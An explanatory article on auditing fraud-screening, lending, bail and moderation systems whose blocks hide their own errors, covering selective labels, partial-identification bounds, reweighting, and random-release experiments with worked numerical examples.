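# Auditing AI systems that block, screen and remove: how errors are found when the prevented harm cannot be observed

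## Why a system that prevents harm hides its own mistakes

Many automated systems act before harm occurs. A bank's software refuses a card payment that looks fraudulent, a border agency's screening programme selects a traveller for a search, and a social network's classifier removes a post or closes an account. Auditing such a system means finding out how often it is wrong and how much harm it prevents. Both are hard to measure because, once the system intervenes, auditors cannot observe what would have happened otherwise.

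Suppose a shopper orders £180 headphones online, and the bank's fraud model gives the order a high risk score because it comes from an unfamiliar device in another country. The bank refuses the payment. If the shopper was a thief with a stolen card number, the refusal prevented a £180 loss. If the shopper was the cardholder on holiday, the shop lost a sale and the customer probably buys the headphones elsewhere. The shop's records show one declined order in both cases.

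If a payment goes through, it probably becomes clear within weeks whether it was fraudulent, because a defrauded cardholder disputes the charge and the bank reverses it (a "chargeback"). A refused payment never produces a chargeback. As Tocker (2022) wrote in *Virtual Control Group* about fraud screening at Meta and similar firms, "we don't know for sure if a user is bad once blocked". Complaints are also limited evidence of mistakes. Riskified, which sells fraud screening to online shops, reports in *How Consumers Respond To False Declines* that only a small percentage of declined customers ever contact the shop, and that fraudsters also write in claiming they were wrongly declined.

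Manapat's talk *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, about fraud screening at the payments company Stripe, starts from the problem that the models determine actions, and those actions change the outcomes an evaluator would need. Weather forecasts do not have this problem, since forecasting rain does not stop it.

### Four outcomes, two of them out of sight

Call the system's judgement that something is harmful a flag. Every payment then falls into one of four cells.

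| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and blocked | Correct flag: the operator cannot tell it from a false positive | False positive: the operator cannot tell it from a correct flag |
| Not flagged, let through | Miss: comes to light if a victim complains | Correct pass: presumed if nobody complains |

The operator logs what it refused, so it knows the total of the top row but not how many of those refusals were correct. Its figures for the bottom row, the cases it let through, are more reliable but still imperfect. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for British banks, points out that victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realise what happened. Until they do, the missed scam is counted as a correct pass. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" for data like these, which record the true outcome only for cases that were let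 through.

European fraud statistics also cover only the bottom row. The European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on reporting requirements for fraud data under Article 96(6) PSD2* (2018) tell payment firms to report only payments they executed and to leave out any they blocked on suspicion, so the resulting figures count only the fraud that the firms missed.

Four measures summarise the table, and people mix them up constantly:

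- *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct: correct flags divided by all flags.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of all harmless cases that the system flags: false positives divided by everything harmless.
- *Recall* is the share of all harmful cases that the system flags: correct flags divided by everything harmful.
- The *base rate* is the share of harmful cases in everything the system looks at.

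In an invented example, a bank screens 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, a base rate of 0.1%. Its model catches 900 of the frauds (recall 90%) and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless payments, which comes to 9,990. The model classifies about 99% of all payments correctly, but only 900 of its 10,890 flags are correct. Its precision is therefore about 8%, meaning that about eleven in twelve refused customers did nothing wrong.

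The bank can see little of that beyond its 10,890 refusals, the 100 frauds that victims reported afterwards, and the 989,010 payments about which nobody complained. All four measures depend on how many flags were correct, which the bank does not know. Its records are consistent with every flag being correct, which would make precision 100% and recall 99%, and with none being correct, which would make both zero.

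The false positive rate, by contrast, would be only 1.1% even if all 10,890 flags were wrong, because it is a share of all harmless payments, which far outnumber the flags. A bank could therefore truthfully report that it flags only about one harmless payment in a hundred without knowing whether any of its flags were right.

An outsider can measure this rate for particular kinds of payment by making payments known to be genuine. Ali (2020), in *Investigation of 3-D Secure's Model for Fraud Detection*, did roughly this with 3-D Secure 2.0, a protocol that checks who is making an online card payment. Ali paid on two websites while varying the device data, amount and region. The system declined fewer than 5% of payments made from the card's home region with nothing else changed, and about 40% when one factor was changed. It declined about 60% of payments from a foreign region, and a further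 change in device or amount made refusal nearly certain. These refusals were false positives because Ali had made all the payments. The experiment shows which kinds of genuine payment the system tends to refuse, but not how many customers make such payments or what share of all refusals is mistaken.

### Rare harms make most flags false

The low precision in the invented example comes mostly from the low base rate of fraud. If one payment in ten were fraudulent, the same model, with the same recall and false positive rate, would have a precision of 91%, because there would be more fraud to find and fewer harmless payments to flag by mistake.

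Real card fraud is rarer than one in a thousand payments. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* gives 17.06 million fraudulent payments out of 111.05 billion made in 2024 with cards issued in the European Economic Area, or 0.015%. The rate was 0.068% for remote payments, which are mostly online, and 0.003% for payments in person. At 0.015%, about one in 75 of the example model's flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct, it could flag no more than about one in 7,400 harmless payments.

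These official rates are somewhat too low for this purpose because they leave out the fraud that banks blocked. Tripling the rate to account for that fraud still gives a precision of only about 4%.

In *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017) tested the machine-learning system then in use at the Spanish bank BBVA and their own replacement for it. They scored 1.852 million past payments and treated the bank's fraud reports as the truth, which let them fill in all four cells of the confusion matrix. At a recall of 89%, BBVA's system missed 4,741 frauds and flagged 289,124 harmless payments. Its false positive rate works out at about 16%. Its precision was 0.1166, so 88% of its flags were wrong.

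Neither figure describes what BBVA's customers experienced, because the test used only cards that had suffered at least one fraud. About 2.3% of the payments on those cards were fraudulent, some 150 times the European average. In the bank's full log of about 900 million entries, the share was closer to 0.014%. If anything, then, the test overstated the system's precision. It also doesn't show whether the system would refuse 16% of genuine payments on cards with no history of fraud, a rate that would soon lose a bank its customers.

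A quoted "false positive rate" needs a definition, because people use the term for different quantities. Tocker uses it for the share of harmless payments among those blocked, which is one minus precision. On BBVA's numbers, that definition gives 88% instead of 16%. Wedge and colleagues repeat an industry estimate that false positive rates of 10 to 15% are common and that one flag in five is correct. Under the definitions above, both can be true only if at least 2.4% of the payments are fraudulent, which is far above the real figure for card payments as a whole. Either the estimate describes payments that something else had already filtered, or somebody has used the term loosely.

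### Correct flags and prevented harm

An auditor who knew whether every flag was correct would still not know how much harm the system had prevented. *Prevented harm* is the difference between the harm that occurs with the system in place and the harm that would have occurred without it, and it is easy to confuse with the number of correct flags.

In 2025, according to the best-known British figure, from UK Finance, banks prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud (payments made by someone other than the account holder), or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal. Losses of this type came to £703 million, so the prevented amount is 70% of the two combined. The £1.68 billion measures harm averted only if the stopped payments really were fraudulent and thieves who failed with one card did not go on to succeed with the next.

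The amount of fraud prevented is also an odd measure of protection, because it can fall when customers are better off. For online, telephone and mobile banking, it fell by 10% in 2025 while losses fell by 27%, presumably because there were fewer attacks to stop. Across all unauthorised fraud, the amount prevented rose by 11%, which UK Finance itself takes as a sign that criminals were attacking more.

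Criminals may also respond to a block by changing their method. Unauthorised losses fell by 5% in 2025, but losses to authorised fraud, in which a criminal tricks the account holder into sending the money, rose by 19% to £576 million. Jonathan Frost of BioCatch says in the accompanying press release (UK Finance, 2026) that criminals have shifted from hacking systems to manipulating people. BioCatch has a commercial interest in this explanation because it sells tools for detecting such manipulation. But the EBA (2025) describes a similar pattern on the continent, where newer frauds often target payments exempt from strong authentication (the EU's requirement of two independent proofs of identity) or trick users into authenticating the payment themselves.

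This evidence is consistent with displacement but doesn't prove it. Some of the scams that British banks logged in 2025 began years earlier, and authorised fraud might have grown anyway as more of life moved online. Still, the possibility of displacement complicates a striking comparison. Card fraud rates in Europe are about seventeen times higher when the other party is outside the European Economic Area, where strong authentication is not a legal requirement, than for domestic payments. The EBA and ECB take this as a sign that authentication works, and it probably does. But if some thieves respond by using stolen cards at foreign shops, that shift lowers the domestic rate and raises the foreign one, so the ratio overstates how much fraud the rule prevented.

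A system can have high precision and still prevent little harm. For example, if a bank correctly stops 900 fraudulent payments of £100 each, but the thieves then get 800 of them through with other cards, the bank has prevented only £10,000 of the £90,000 in fraud that it reports preventing.

A checkpoint may also be worth having even if it catches almost nobody and annoys thousands of harmless people, because offenders know about it and stay away. A perfect deterrent would have a precision of zero, because no offender would turn up and every flag would be false. Low precision therefore does not show that a system is useless, but an operator with no other evidence that its system works can always claim deterrence.

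Researchers have found the same gap in automated decisions outside fraud. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions test most such systems for predictive accuracy and hold nobody accountable for improving outcomes. One of their examples is an early-warning system for school dropouts in Wisconsin. Even accurate predictions do not keep students in school by themselves, and an observational study suggested that the system had weak or no effects on student success.

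### What is left to examine after a block

How well an auditor can check whether a flag was correct depends on what evidence remains after the block. When a social network removes a post, the post normally stays on the company's servers, so a second reviewer can read it a month later and decide again whether it broke the rules. This is also what makes appeals possible. The second review can settle whether the post broke the rules, but no one can know how it would have affected readers if it had stayed up.

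When a payment is refused, the evidence that would have shown whether it was fraudulent never comes into existence. Human analysts can still study the amount, the device and the delivery address, but if the model was wrong, these are the same clues that misled it. Tocker calls manual labelling of fraud "extremely noisy". Some banks partly get around this by asking the cardholder, who knows whether they attempted the payment. The answer fills in a cell of the table, but only for the customers who reply.

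A security agency's decision to keep a passenger off a flight is even harder to check, because it concerns what the passenger might have done later. No second reviewer can look that up, and asking the passenger is not much use, particularly if the decision was based on a secret watchlist that nobody has told the passenger about.

### Who pays for which mistake

Operators may put less effort into finding false positives because these errors usually hurt them less than misses do. A miss leaves a victim who complains and a loss that can be measured, and a serious enough one leads to press coverage and an inquiry. False positives affect scattered people who each lose a little, and many never learn that a system flagged them. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same imbalance in lending. A lender that approves a bad loan sees the default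 in its accounts, but when it rejects someone who would have repaid, no record of the mistake exists and the harm falls on the applicant.

The BBVA study allows a rough estimate of what each of the two errors costs the bank. Wedge and colleagues assumed that the bank refunds undetected fraud in full. For a false positive, they counted only the card fee the bank loses, 1.75% of the payment, and assumed that half of the refused sales go through on a second try. Under these assumptions, a miss cost the bank about €26 on average and a false positive about €1.10. These figures exclude the customer's embarrassment and the shop's lost sale.

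The researchers' own model at first made 53,592 false positives (payments wrongly refused), far fewer than BBVA's system, but it let through too many large frauds and would have cost the bank more overall. Because of those costs, they retuned it to give more weight to large payments. False positives rose by nearly 80,000, to 133,254, but the bank's estimated total cost fell from about €678,000 to €255,000.

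Regulation can have the same effect. British banks must reimburse most customers who are tricked into authorising a payment to a scammer, so missing a scam now costs a bank more. UK Finance puts the total reimbursed in 2025 at £354 million. When a bank refuses a genuine payment, it owes no refund because no money has left the account.

Businesses do face some commercial pressure to find these mistakes. In the BBVA test, each false positive cost little, but there were so many that together they cost the bank more than the misses did, €319,000 against €125,000. Shops have more at stake than banks. A survey by the research firm Javelin, which Wedge and colleagues cite, found that 32% of shoppers stopped buying from a merchant after a declined payment. Javelin also put wrongly blocked sales at $118 billion, against $9 billion of card fraud. The larger number deserves some caution, because Riskified,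 which commissioned a Javelin paper on the subject, sells to merchants who worry about this. Still, a shop that suspects it is turning away good customers has a financial reason to find out, whereas a government agency loses no sale when it stops the wrong traveller.

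## What can be inferred from the cases that were let through

An operator looking for its mistakes will usually start with the outcomes it already has, which come from the cases it let through. These outcomes provide some information about the blocked cases, but how much depends on what the auditor is willing to assume.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this difficulty its name. In the usual notation, X is what the operator records about a case, such as the amount, device and country for a payment. A is the decision, which is 1 if the system lets the case through and 0 if it blocks it. Y is the truth, which is 1 if the case is harmful, or would have been had it gone through, and 0 otherwise. The operator has X and A for every case, but Y only where A = 1.

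For cases of a given kind x, the harmful share is:

P(Y=1 | x) = P(A=1 | x) × P(Y=1 | A=1, x) + P(A=0 | x) × P(Y=1 | A=0, x)

The operator can calculate every term on the right except the last, the harmful share among blocked cases of kind x, which is also the system's precision for those cases. If a bank allows 40% of payments from new devices, and 5% of the allowed payments prove fraudulent, the fraud rate for all new-device payments is 2% plus 0.6 times the unknown fraud rate among the blocked ones, so it could be anywhere from 2% to 62%.

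### A million payments

Suppose a bank screens 1,000,000 payments and blocks 100,000 of them, far more than a real bank would. Of the 900,000 payments it allows, 10,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Let k be the number of blocked payments that were fraudulent. Precision is then k / 100,000 and recall is k / (k + 10,000). The bank's records show only that k is between 0 and 100,000.

| Fraud among the blocked payments (k) | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Base rate |
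|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10.1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 50% | 9.2% | 2% |
| 50,000 | 50% | 83% | 5.3% | 6% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 91% | 0% | 11% |

Without further assumptions, precision can be anything from 0 to 100% and recall anything from 0 to about 91%. Recall can't reach 100% because the bank knows it missed 10,000 frauds. Econometricians call such ranges worst-case bounds, and they call reporting a range instead of a single answer partial identification. More data of the same kind would not narrow them, since ten million payments in the same proportions would give the same bounds.

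Recall rises much faster than precision as k grows. If only one flag in ten is correct, the bank still stops half of all attempted fraud, and it could advertise that figure without mentioning the 90,000 genuine payments it refused.

### Testing a replacement on old decisions

Suppose the bank tests a new model on the payments whose outcomes it knows. The new model flags 6,000 of the 10,000 frauds that got through, so its measured recall is 60%. If the 100,000 blocked payments contained another 30,000 frauds, the new model's true recall could be as low as 15% (if it catches none of those) or as high as 90% (if it catches all of them). The test favours models that catch the fraud the old model missed, even if they catch none of the fraud the old model blocked.

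D'Amour ran into the same problem as a graduate student, while consulting for a company that wanted to automate small loans. Repayment records showed whether the loans that human officers had approved but the candidate model would have refused were repaid. There were no such records for the loans that the model would have approved but the officers had refused, because those loans were never made. An operator's own data can therefore show that it should block more, but can rarely show that it should block less.

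Suppose the new model would block 5,000 payments that the old one allowed, 2,000 of them fraudulent, and would release 20,000 that the old one blocked. The new model makes 19,000 fewer mistakes than the old one if all 20,000 released payments are genuine, and 21,000 more if all are fraudulent. The uncertainty therefore spans 40,000 mistakes, twice the number of released payments. D'Amour shows that this relationship holds in general when both kinds of mistake count equally and there is one live system to compare with.

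### When reweighting works

The standard way to correct an unrepresentative sample is to reweight it. Suppose the bank receives 1,000 payments of one kind and allows 100, of which 20 are fraudulent. Each allowed payment counts as ten, so the bank estimates that 200 of the 1,000 are fraudulent. It saw 20 of these, so it infers that the other 180 were among the 900 payments it blocked, which gives its blocks an estimated precision of 20%.

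Auditors can use the allowed cases to estimate the risk of the blocked ones only if two conditions hold. The system must let through some cases of every kind, a condition called overlap, and the allowed cases of each kind must be as risky, on average, as the blocked ones. The second condition fails if whoever made the decision used information that is missing from the records.

A fully automatic system with a fixed threshold violates the overlap condition. If it blocks every payment that scores above 80 out of 100, there are no allowed payments above 80 to reweight. The weight is one divided by the probability of release, which is zero for payments above 80, so the weight is undefined.

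Human reviewers usually let some suspicious cases through, but they choose which ones. If analysts phoned the 1,000 customers and released the 100 payments whose owners sounded most convincing, those 100 are probably safer than the rest, which would make the estimate of 200 frauds too low. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, call the kind of evidence these calls provide "soft information" and give interviews, free text and unlogged history as examples.

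The cases that were let through can be reweighted to estimate the harm the blocked ones would have caused, provided that the operator recorded everything the decision was based on and that every kind of case had some chance of being let through. Automating the decision tends to meet the first condition but break the second. Software acts only on inputs that the operator can log, but if it blocks every case above a fixed score, there are no let-through cases above that score to reweight. Releasing some flagged cases at random would meet both conditions.

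### What further assumptions buy

An auditor without random releases can still narrow the bounds by making assumptions about the blocked cases. The table applies several such assumptions to the million payments, using invented inputs.

| Assumption about the blocked payments | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 0–91% |
| At least as risky as the allowed payments | 1.1–100% | 10–91% |
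| Fraud rate 5 to 30 percentage points above that of allowed payments | 6–31% | 38–76% |
| 30,000 came from cards later reported stolen, a count that is off by at most 5,000 | 25–35% | 71–78% |
| As risky as allowed payments with the same recorded features, which gives an estimate of 20,000 frauds | 20% | 67% |

Almost anyone would accept that blocked payments are at least as likely to be fraudulent as allowed ones, since otherwise the bank would do better by blocking payments at random. But this assumption raises the lower bound on precision only to 1.1%, the fraud rate among allowed payments.

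Limiting how much the risk can differ between blocked and allowed cases narrows the estimates much further, but someone has to justify the limits. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) sets such limits separately for each kind of case and derives the tightest possible bounds on recall, the false positive rate and other measures. The method requires overlap, which means that every kind of blocked case must have allowed cases to compare it with. A hard threshold rules out such comparisons, so the bank would have to guess how much riskier its blocked payments are than payments the system allowed because they looked different.

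Rambachan and colleagues also show how an auditor can calculate the "breakdown" level, which is how different the blocked cases would have to be for a conclusion to fail. This is probably the most useful part for an auditor, who then doesn't have to defend a limit on that difference. If a regulator wants at least one flag in five to be correct, the bank in the example meets that standard only if its blocked payments are at least 19 percentage points riskier than its allowed ones. People can then argue about whether a gap that large is plausible.

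The stolen-card row uses a proxy outcome, something countable that stands in for the real one. Lending researchers have used defaults on other credit products as a proxy, because a person refused one loan may have another. A proxy can narrow the bounds a lot, but the bank can check how well it tracks fraud only on allowed payments. It may track fraud differently among blocked payments. For example, if a thief gets nothing from a card, the owner may have no reason to report it.

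The last row gives a single number because it assumes away soft information. It also needs overlap.

If there is no overlap, the auditor can extrapolate from cases just below the threshold. Suppose 8% of payments scoring 80 are fraudulent, and the auditor assumes that this rate changes by at most two percentage points for each point of the score. The rate then lies between 0 and 18% at a score of 85, and between 0 and 48% at a score of 100. The bounds are widest for the payments that the system rates most likely to be fraudulent.

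*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) instead proposes filling in missing outcomes where experts consistently make the same decision, if there is reason to think that their consistency comes from expertise. That may be sensible for training a model, but an audit of those same experts would then assume that their decisions are right, which is what it is meant to test, because a shared prejudice also produces consistent decisions.

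Using evidence about past flags to estimate the current error rate also requires an assumption. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that the same records are compatible with a current error rate of zero and one of 100% unless the outcomes that have not yet arrived are restricted in some way. Deng combines random audits of past cases with a declared limit on how fast the error rate can change. Suppose the audits found 10% of flags wrong, the audited flags are eight weeks old on average, and the operator assumes that the error rate changes by at most half a percentage point a week. The current error rate is then at most 14%, plus a margin for sampling error.

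Score data cannot confirm the assumed half-point drift, and if the true drift is faster, the guarantee weakens accordingly. In tests on three sets of financial-crime data with simulated audits, the procedure authorised automatic decisions for 67% to 84% of cases, but those figures apply only if there is no drift. The procedure also depends on audits eventually revealing the truth, which is doubtful for a payment that never went through.

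### Comparing two live systems

An auditor can calculate exactly how many more mistakes one system makes than another. Suppose a bank randomly assigns a million payments to each of two systems. The stricter system blocks 100,000 payments and lets 10,000 frauds through, while the more lenient one blocks 80,000 and lets 12,000 frauds through.

Because the assignment is random, each million contains about the same unknown number of attempted frauds, T. The strict system blocked 100,000 payments and missed 10,000 frauds. It therefore caught T − 10,000 frauds and wrongly blocked 100,000 − (T − 10,000), or 110,000 − T, genuine payments. The same calculation for the lenient system gives 92,000 − T. Subtracting one from the other removes T and shows that the lenient system wrongly blocks about 18,000 fewer payments. It also misses 2,000 more frauds.

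Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues prove the general version of this result in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). The error rates of the individual systems stay unknown. The lenient system's flags could all be wrong (if T is 12,000) or all be right (if T is 92,000). The result also requires that outcomes depend only on the decision, not on which system made it. That condition would fail if thieves noticed the lenient system and directed their attempts towards it.

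Which system is better depends on the cost of each mistake. In the BBVA test, a miss cost about €26 and a false positive about €1.10. At those rates, moving to the lenient system would cost the bank €52,000 in extra fraud and save it about €20,000, so it would keep the strict one. This calculation covers only the bank's costs, and the customers behind the 18,000 extra refusals might prefer the lenient system.

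Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether arrested people must post cash bail. In a random subset of cases, the judge saw a recommendation produced by applying a fixed formula to scores from the Public Safety Assessment, which are based on age and criminal history. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of the cases where the judge had not seen it and 24% of the cases where the judge had.

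The recommendations did not significantly change how often the judge misclassified people. Because the tool never made decisions alone, the researchers could only put bounds on how often it would misclassify people by itself. The bounds still showed that it would do so more often than the judge for two of the three outcomes (missed court dates and new violent crime). It tended to recommend cash bail more often than the judge did for people who would have caused no trouble if released.

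### Retraining on filtered data

Fraud changes over time, so operators retrain their models on recent data, which the previous model has filtered. Suppose 20% of payments from new devices are fraudulent. A model learns this and blocks the riskiest 90% of them, and the fraud rate among the remaining 10% is 2%. If the bank then retrains using only payments with known outcomes, the training data has a 2% fraud rate for new devices. The next model scores them as fairly safe and lets most of them through, and the fraud comes back. Before that happens, the bank records less fraud, and a manager might reasonably ask whether such strict screening is still necessary.

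In this example the bank at least discovers its mistake, because the fraud it lets back in produces complaints. A model that blocks too much gets no such correction. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that one round of retraining on accepted cases alone can produce a model as far from the correct one as the range of possible models allows, even if the population never changes.

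One proof uses a population with two kinds of people, one making up 90% and the other 10%. In lending terms, everyone would repay. If the initial model favours the 10%, only they get loans. They all repay, and retraining on those outcomes makes the model favour them as strongly as its settings permit. Retraining on everyone's outcomes would have led to loans for everybody. The model has only one adjustable number, so the result shows what can go wrong but not how often it does.

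One proposed solution keeps rejected applicants in the training data. For each one, the lender specifies a range for the probability of repayment (0 to 100% if it knows nothing) and trains the model against the worst case within that range. A theorem shows that repeated retraining then stays within a bounded distance of the stable model that full information would produce, provided that the training objective is mathematically well-behaved and the population does not react too strongly when the model changes. The theorem does not prove that retraining ever settles on a single model.

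The bound shrinks as the ranges get narrower. To narrow them, the lender has to know how quickly the probability of repayment can change between similar applicants. If the lender uses a hard threshold, it cannot learn this from the accepted cases. In a simulation of 400 rounds of lending, the method came closer to the full-information model than any of the alternatives did, but in the main runs it was given the correct rate of change. Overstating that rate by half increased the method's final distance from the full-information model by about a third.

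Operators can avoid discarding blocked cases by labelling them all as fraud. Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) describe this as common practice in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*. They simulated its effect using more than 500,000 online applications to open a bank account, about 1% of them fraudulent. At each step they counted the cases that earlier models had flagged as confirmed fraud, retrained the model, and set the threshold so that the false positive rate appeared to be 5%.

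False positives from one round became examples of fraud in the next, so the new model learned to flag similar people. The data used to set the threshold contained the same errors, so many of those wrong flags were counted as correct. Over four rounds, the real false positive rate for older applicants rose from 8% to 30%, while a bank relying on its own labels would still have believed the overall rate was 5%. The gap between age groups also widened, even when each group had a separate threshold set to make their apparent rates match.

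### Equal treatment of groups

Allowed cases also give a misleading picture of whether a system wrongly blocks one group more than another. Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 harmless people, and the system blocks 100 in one group and 400 in the other. The false positive rates are 10% and 40%. But among the people the system let through, the rate is zero in both groups, because it blocked none of them.

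*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that measuring fairness only on accepted cases can hide gaps between groups. The gap in "equality of opportunity", defined there as equal false positive rates, is always zero among accepted cases. The paper also proves that two other measures, which compare the accuracy of decisions and the share of qualified people in each group, can show no gap among accepted cases when there is one in the whole population.

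Differences between groups that appear in the data may not be real. Rambachan and colleagues studied personal loan applications at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. When they ignored unrecorded differences between funded and unfunded applications, a standard credit score appeared more accurate for people with higher incomes. They then calculated how large those unrecorded differences would have to be for the gap to vanish, and left readers to judge whether differences that large were plausible. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) could infer more from bail decisions in New York City, because judges were assigned to cases almost at random, which gave the researchers information about defendants whom a particular judge had detained.

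An auditor might also ask whether the operator could have used a fairer rule without losing accuracy. Under American employment law, a selection practice that disadvantages a protected group is unlawful if a less discriminatory one would serve the employer's legitimate interests. Liu, Molinari and Velez show how to look for such a rule without knowing the missing outcomes. The auditor fills in each missing outcome with the current algorithm's decision, which assumes that the algorithm made no mistakes on those cases. If another algorithm still makes fewer errors for both groups, without widening the gap in how often each group is flagged, it is better whatever the true outcomes are.

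Failing this test is strong evidence against an operator, but passing it means only that the current algorithm would be justified under some possible set of missing outcomes. The proof also requires every kind of case to include some with known outcomes, both harmful and harmless, so it does not cover a system that blocks everything above a fixed score.

Valdrighi and colleagues show how a lender can guarantee fairness from the data it can see. Suppose the lender wants accuracy to differ by no more than five percentage points between groups. It first fills in the missing outcomes with predictions. The guarantee holds if the accuracy gap in the completed data is at most 2.5 points and the prediction errors among rejected applicants, multiplied by each group's rejection rate, add up to no more than another 2.5. Equal false positive rates require stricter limits. To estimate the errors among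 rejected applicants, the lender again needs overlap, meaning that anyone it might now reject must have had some chance of acceptance under an earlier policy.

The simulated lender got this overlap by approving riskier applicants. It ended with a gap of three percentage points in the share of creditworthy people approved, while fairness methods that used data only from accepted applicants ended with gaps of 30 to 41 points. But it made less money, starting with 1,000 units and finishing with about 1,250, compared with about 1,630 under the other methods.

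## Experiments that let some flagged cases through

The simulated lender got its evidence about rejected applicants by accepting some of them. A payment company can do the same on purpose by letting through a small, random share of flagged payments and waiting to see which the cardholders dispute. This release sample estimates the share of blocked payments that were fraudulent, which ordinary records don't show, and it requires no assumption about how blocked payments differ from allowed ones.

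In the 2018 talk on Stripe's fraud models, Manapat says that a model trained at the end of 2014 did clearly worse than one trained a year earlier, although the method and the amount of data were the same. Manapat thought the drop was too large to be caused by fraudsters changing their tactics, which is a common explanation, and attributed it to retraining on filtered data. Stripe therefore needed to let some flagged payments through to estimate what its payments would have looked like without blocking.

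### Five thousand released payments

Manapat's worked example uses the same round numbers as the bank example. Out of a million payments, the model flags 100,000 and misses 10,000 that are fraudulent. The company then gives each flagged payment a 5% chance of release, which lets about 5,000 through. Of these, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent and 1,000 genuine.

Precision is therefore about 80%. Each released payment represents 20 flagged ones, so the model flagged about 80,000 frauds. Adding the 10,000 it missed gives 90,000 attempted frauds, so recall is 80,000 / 90,000, or about 89%. The false positive rate is about 2.2%, because the model wrongly flagged 20,000 of the 910,000 genuine payments. Without the release, the bank's records would have been consistent with any precision from 0 to 100%.

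These are estimates, because a different random 5,000 would have contained a slightly different number of frauds. The usual 95% confidence interval for a share is

0.80 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 5,000) = 0.80 ± 0.011

so precision lies between about 78.9% and 81.1%. Recall is even more certain, between 88.8% and 89.0%, because at this level it hardly changes when the number of flagged frauds moves by a thousand.

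To learn this, the company let through 4,000 frauds that the model had flagged. It therefore stopped only 76,000 of the 90,000 frauds, or 84%, although the model's recall is 89%. If each missed fraud cost €26, as it did for the bank in the BBVA test, the sample would cost about €104,000.

A smaller sample would be much cheaper and often good enough. Releasing 500 payments instead of 5,000 cuts the cost to about €10,000 and widens the margin of error to 3.5 percentage points. If a regulator only wants to know whether at least one flag in five is correct, 50 releases would be enough, since the result would be 80%, plus or minus 11 percentage points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it means releasing four times as many payments and letting through four times as many frauds.

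Cardholders can also take two months to notice and dispute a charge, so Manapat leaves a 60-day gap before treating outcomes as known. Even then, disputes are an imperfect measure of fraud. In a survey of 200 American and British online merchants, nearly half reported a rise in first-party fraud, where the real cardholder buys something with no intention of paying (Mattei and Inhofe, 2024, *E-Commerce Fraud Landscape and Trends*). If the cardholder then disputes the charge, the released payment looks the same as one made with a stolen card. Disputes also miss thefts that cardholders never notice, so those payments are mistaken for genuine purchases.

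### Weighting by the chance of release

Releasing every flagged payment with the same probability wastes money. If the model is reasonably good, a payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent, so releasing it would probably lose money and teach the company little. A payment that scores 51, just above a threshold of 50, could easily be genuine. Manapat therefore recommends lowering the release probability as the score rises, releasing many payments just above the threshold and perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 at the top.

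A plain count of released payments would then mislead, because it would contain too many borderline cases. The remedy is to weight each released payment by one divided by its probability of release. Let pᵢ be the probability that the company releases flagged payment i, and let Yᵢ be 1 if the payment is fraudulent and 0 if it isn't. The company adds up Yᵢ / pᵢ over the payments it released. Payment i enters that sum with probability pᵢ and contributes Yᵢ / pᵢ when it does, so on average it contributes

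pᵢ × (Yᵢ / pᵢ) = Yᵢ

Adding these averages over all flagged payments gives the true number of frauds among them, as long as none of the probabilities is zero. Manapat compares this to estimating how many times somebody flipped a fair coin after hearing that they got ten heads. The best guess is 20 flips, which is ten divided by one half.

The reweighting is safe here because the company selected the payments at random, using probabilities it set itself, rather than having a human reviewer choose them. For each payment, it only has to log the probability, the score, the original decision and the action it actually took.

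Manapat illustrates the calculation with a handful of payments, four of which went through:

| Score | Chance of being let through | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 1 | Genuine |
| 45 | 100% | 1 | Fraud |
| Between 50 and 62 | 25% | 4 | Genuine |
| 65 | 20% | 5 | Fraud |

With a threshold of 50, the flagged weight is 4 + 5 = 9, of which 5 is fraud, so precision is 5/9, or 0.56. The fraud in the whole table weighs 6, so recall is 5/6, or 0.83. The same four rows can be used to evaluate other thresholds. Blocking above 40 would raise recall to 1 and precision to 0.6, while blocking only above 62 would leave recall at 0.83 and raise precision to 1.

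Four payments are too few to prove anything, but with millions a company can use this method to test a looser threshold, which ordinary records almost never allow. It can also test any number of new models on the same data, whereas a live comparison needs separate traffic for each one.

A larger example shows what the company gains by concentrating releases near the threshold. Suppose 20,000 of the 100,000 flagged payments score just above the threshold, and 40% of them are fraudulent. The other 80,000 score higher, and 90% of them are fraudulent. The total is 80,000 frauds, as before.

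| | 5% of everything | 10% near the threshold, 1% above |
|---|---|---|
| Payments released | 5,000 | 2,800 |
| Frauds let through | 4,000 | 1,520 |
| Margin of error, overall precision | 1.0 point | 1.7 points |
| Margin of error, precision near the threshold | 3.0 points | 2.1 points |

The concentrated sample lets through 62% less fraud. It measures precision less accurately overall but more accurately near the threshold, where the company has to decide whether to block more or fewer payments.

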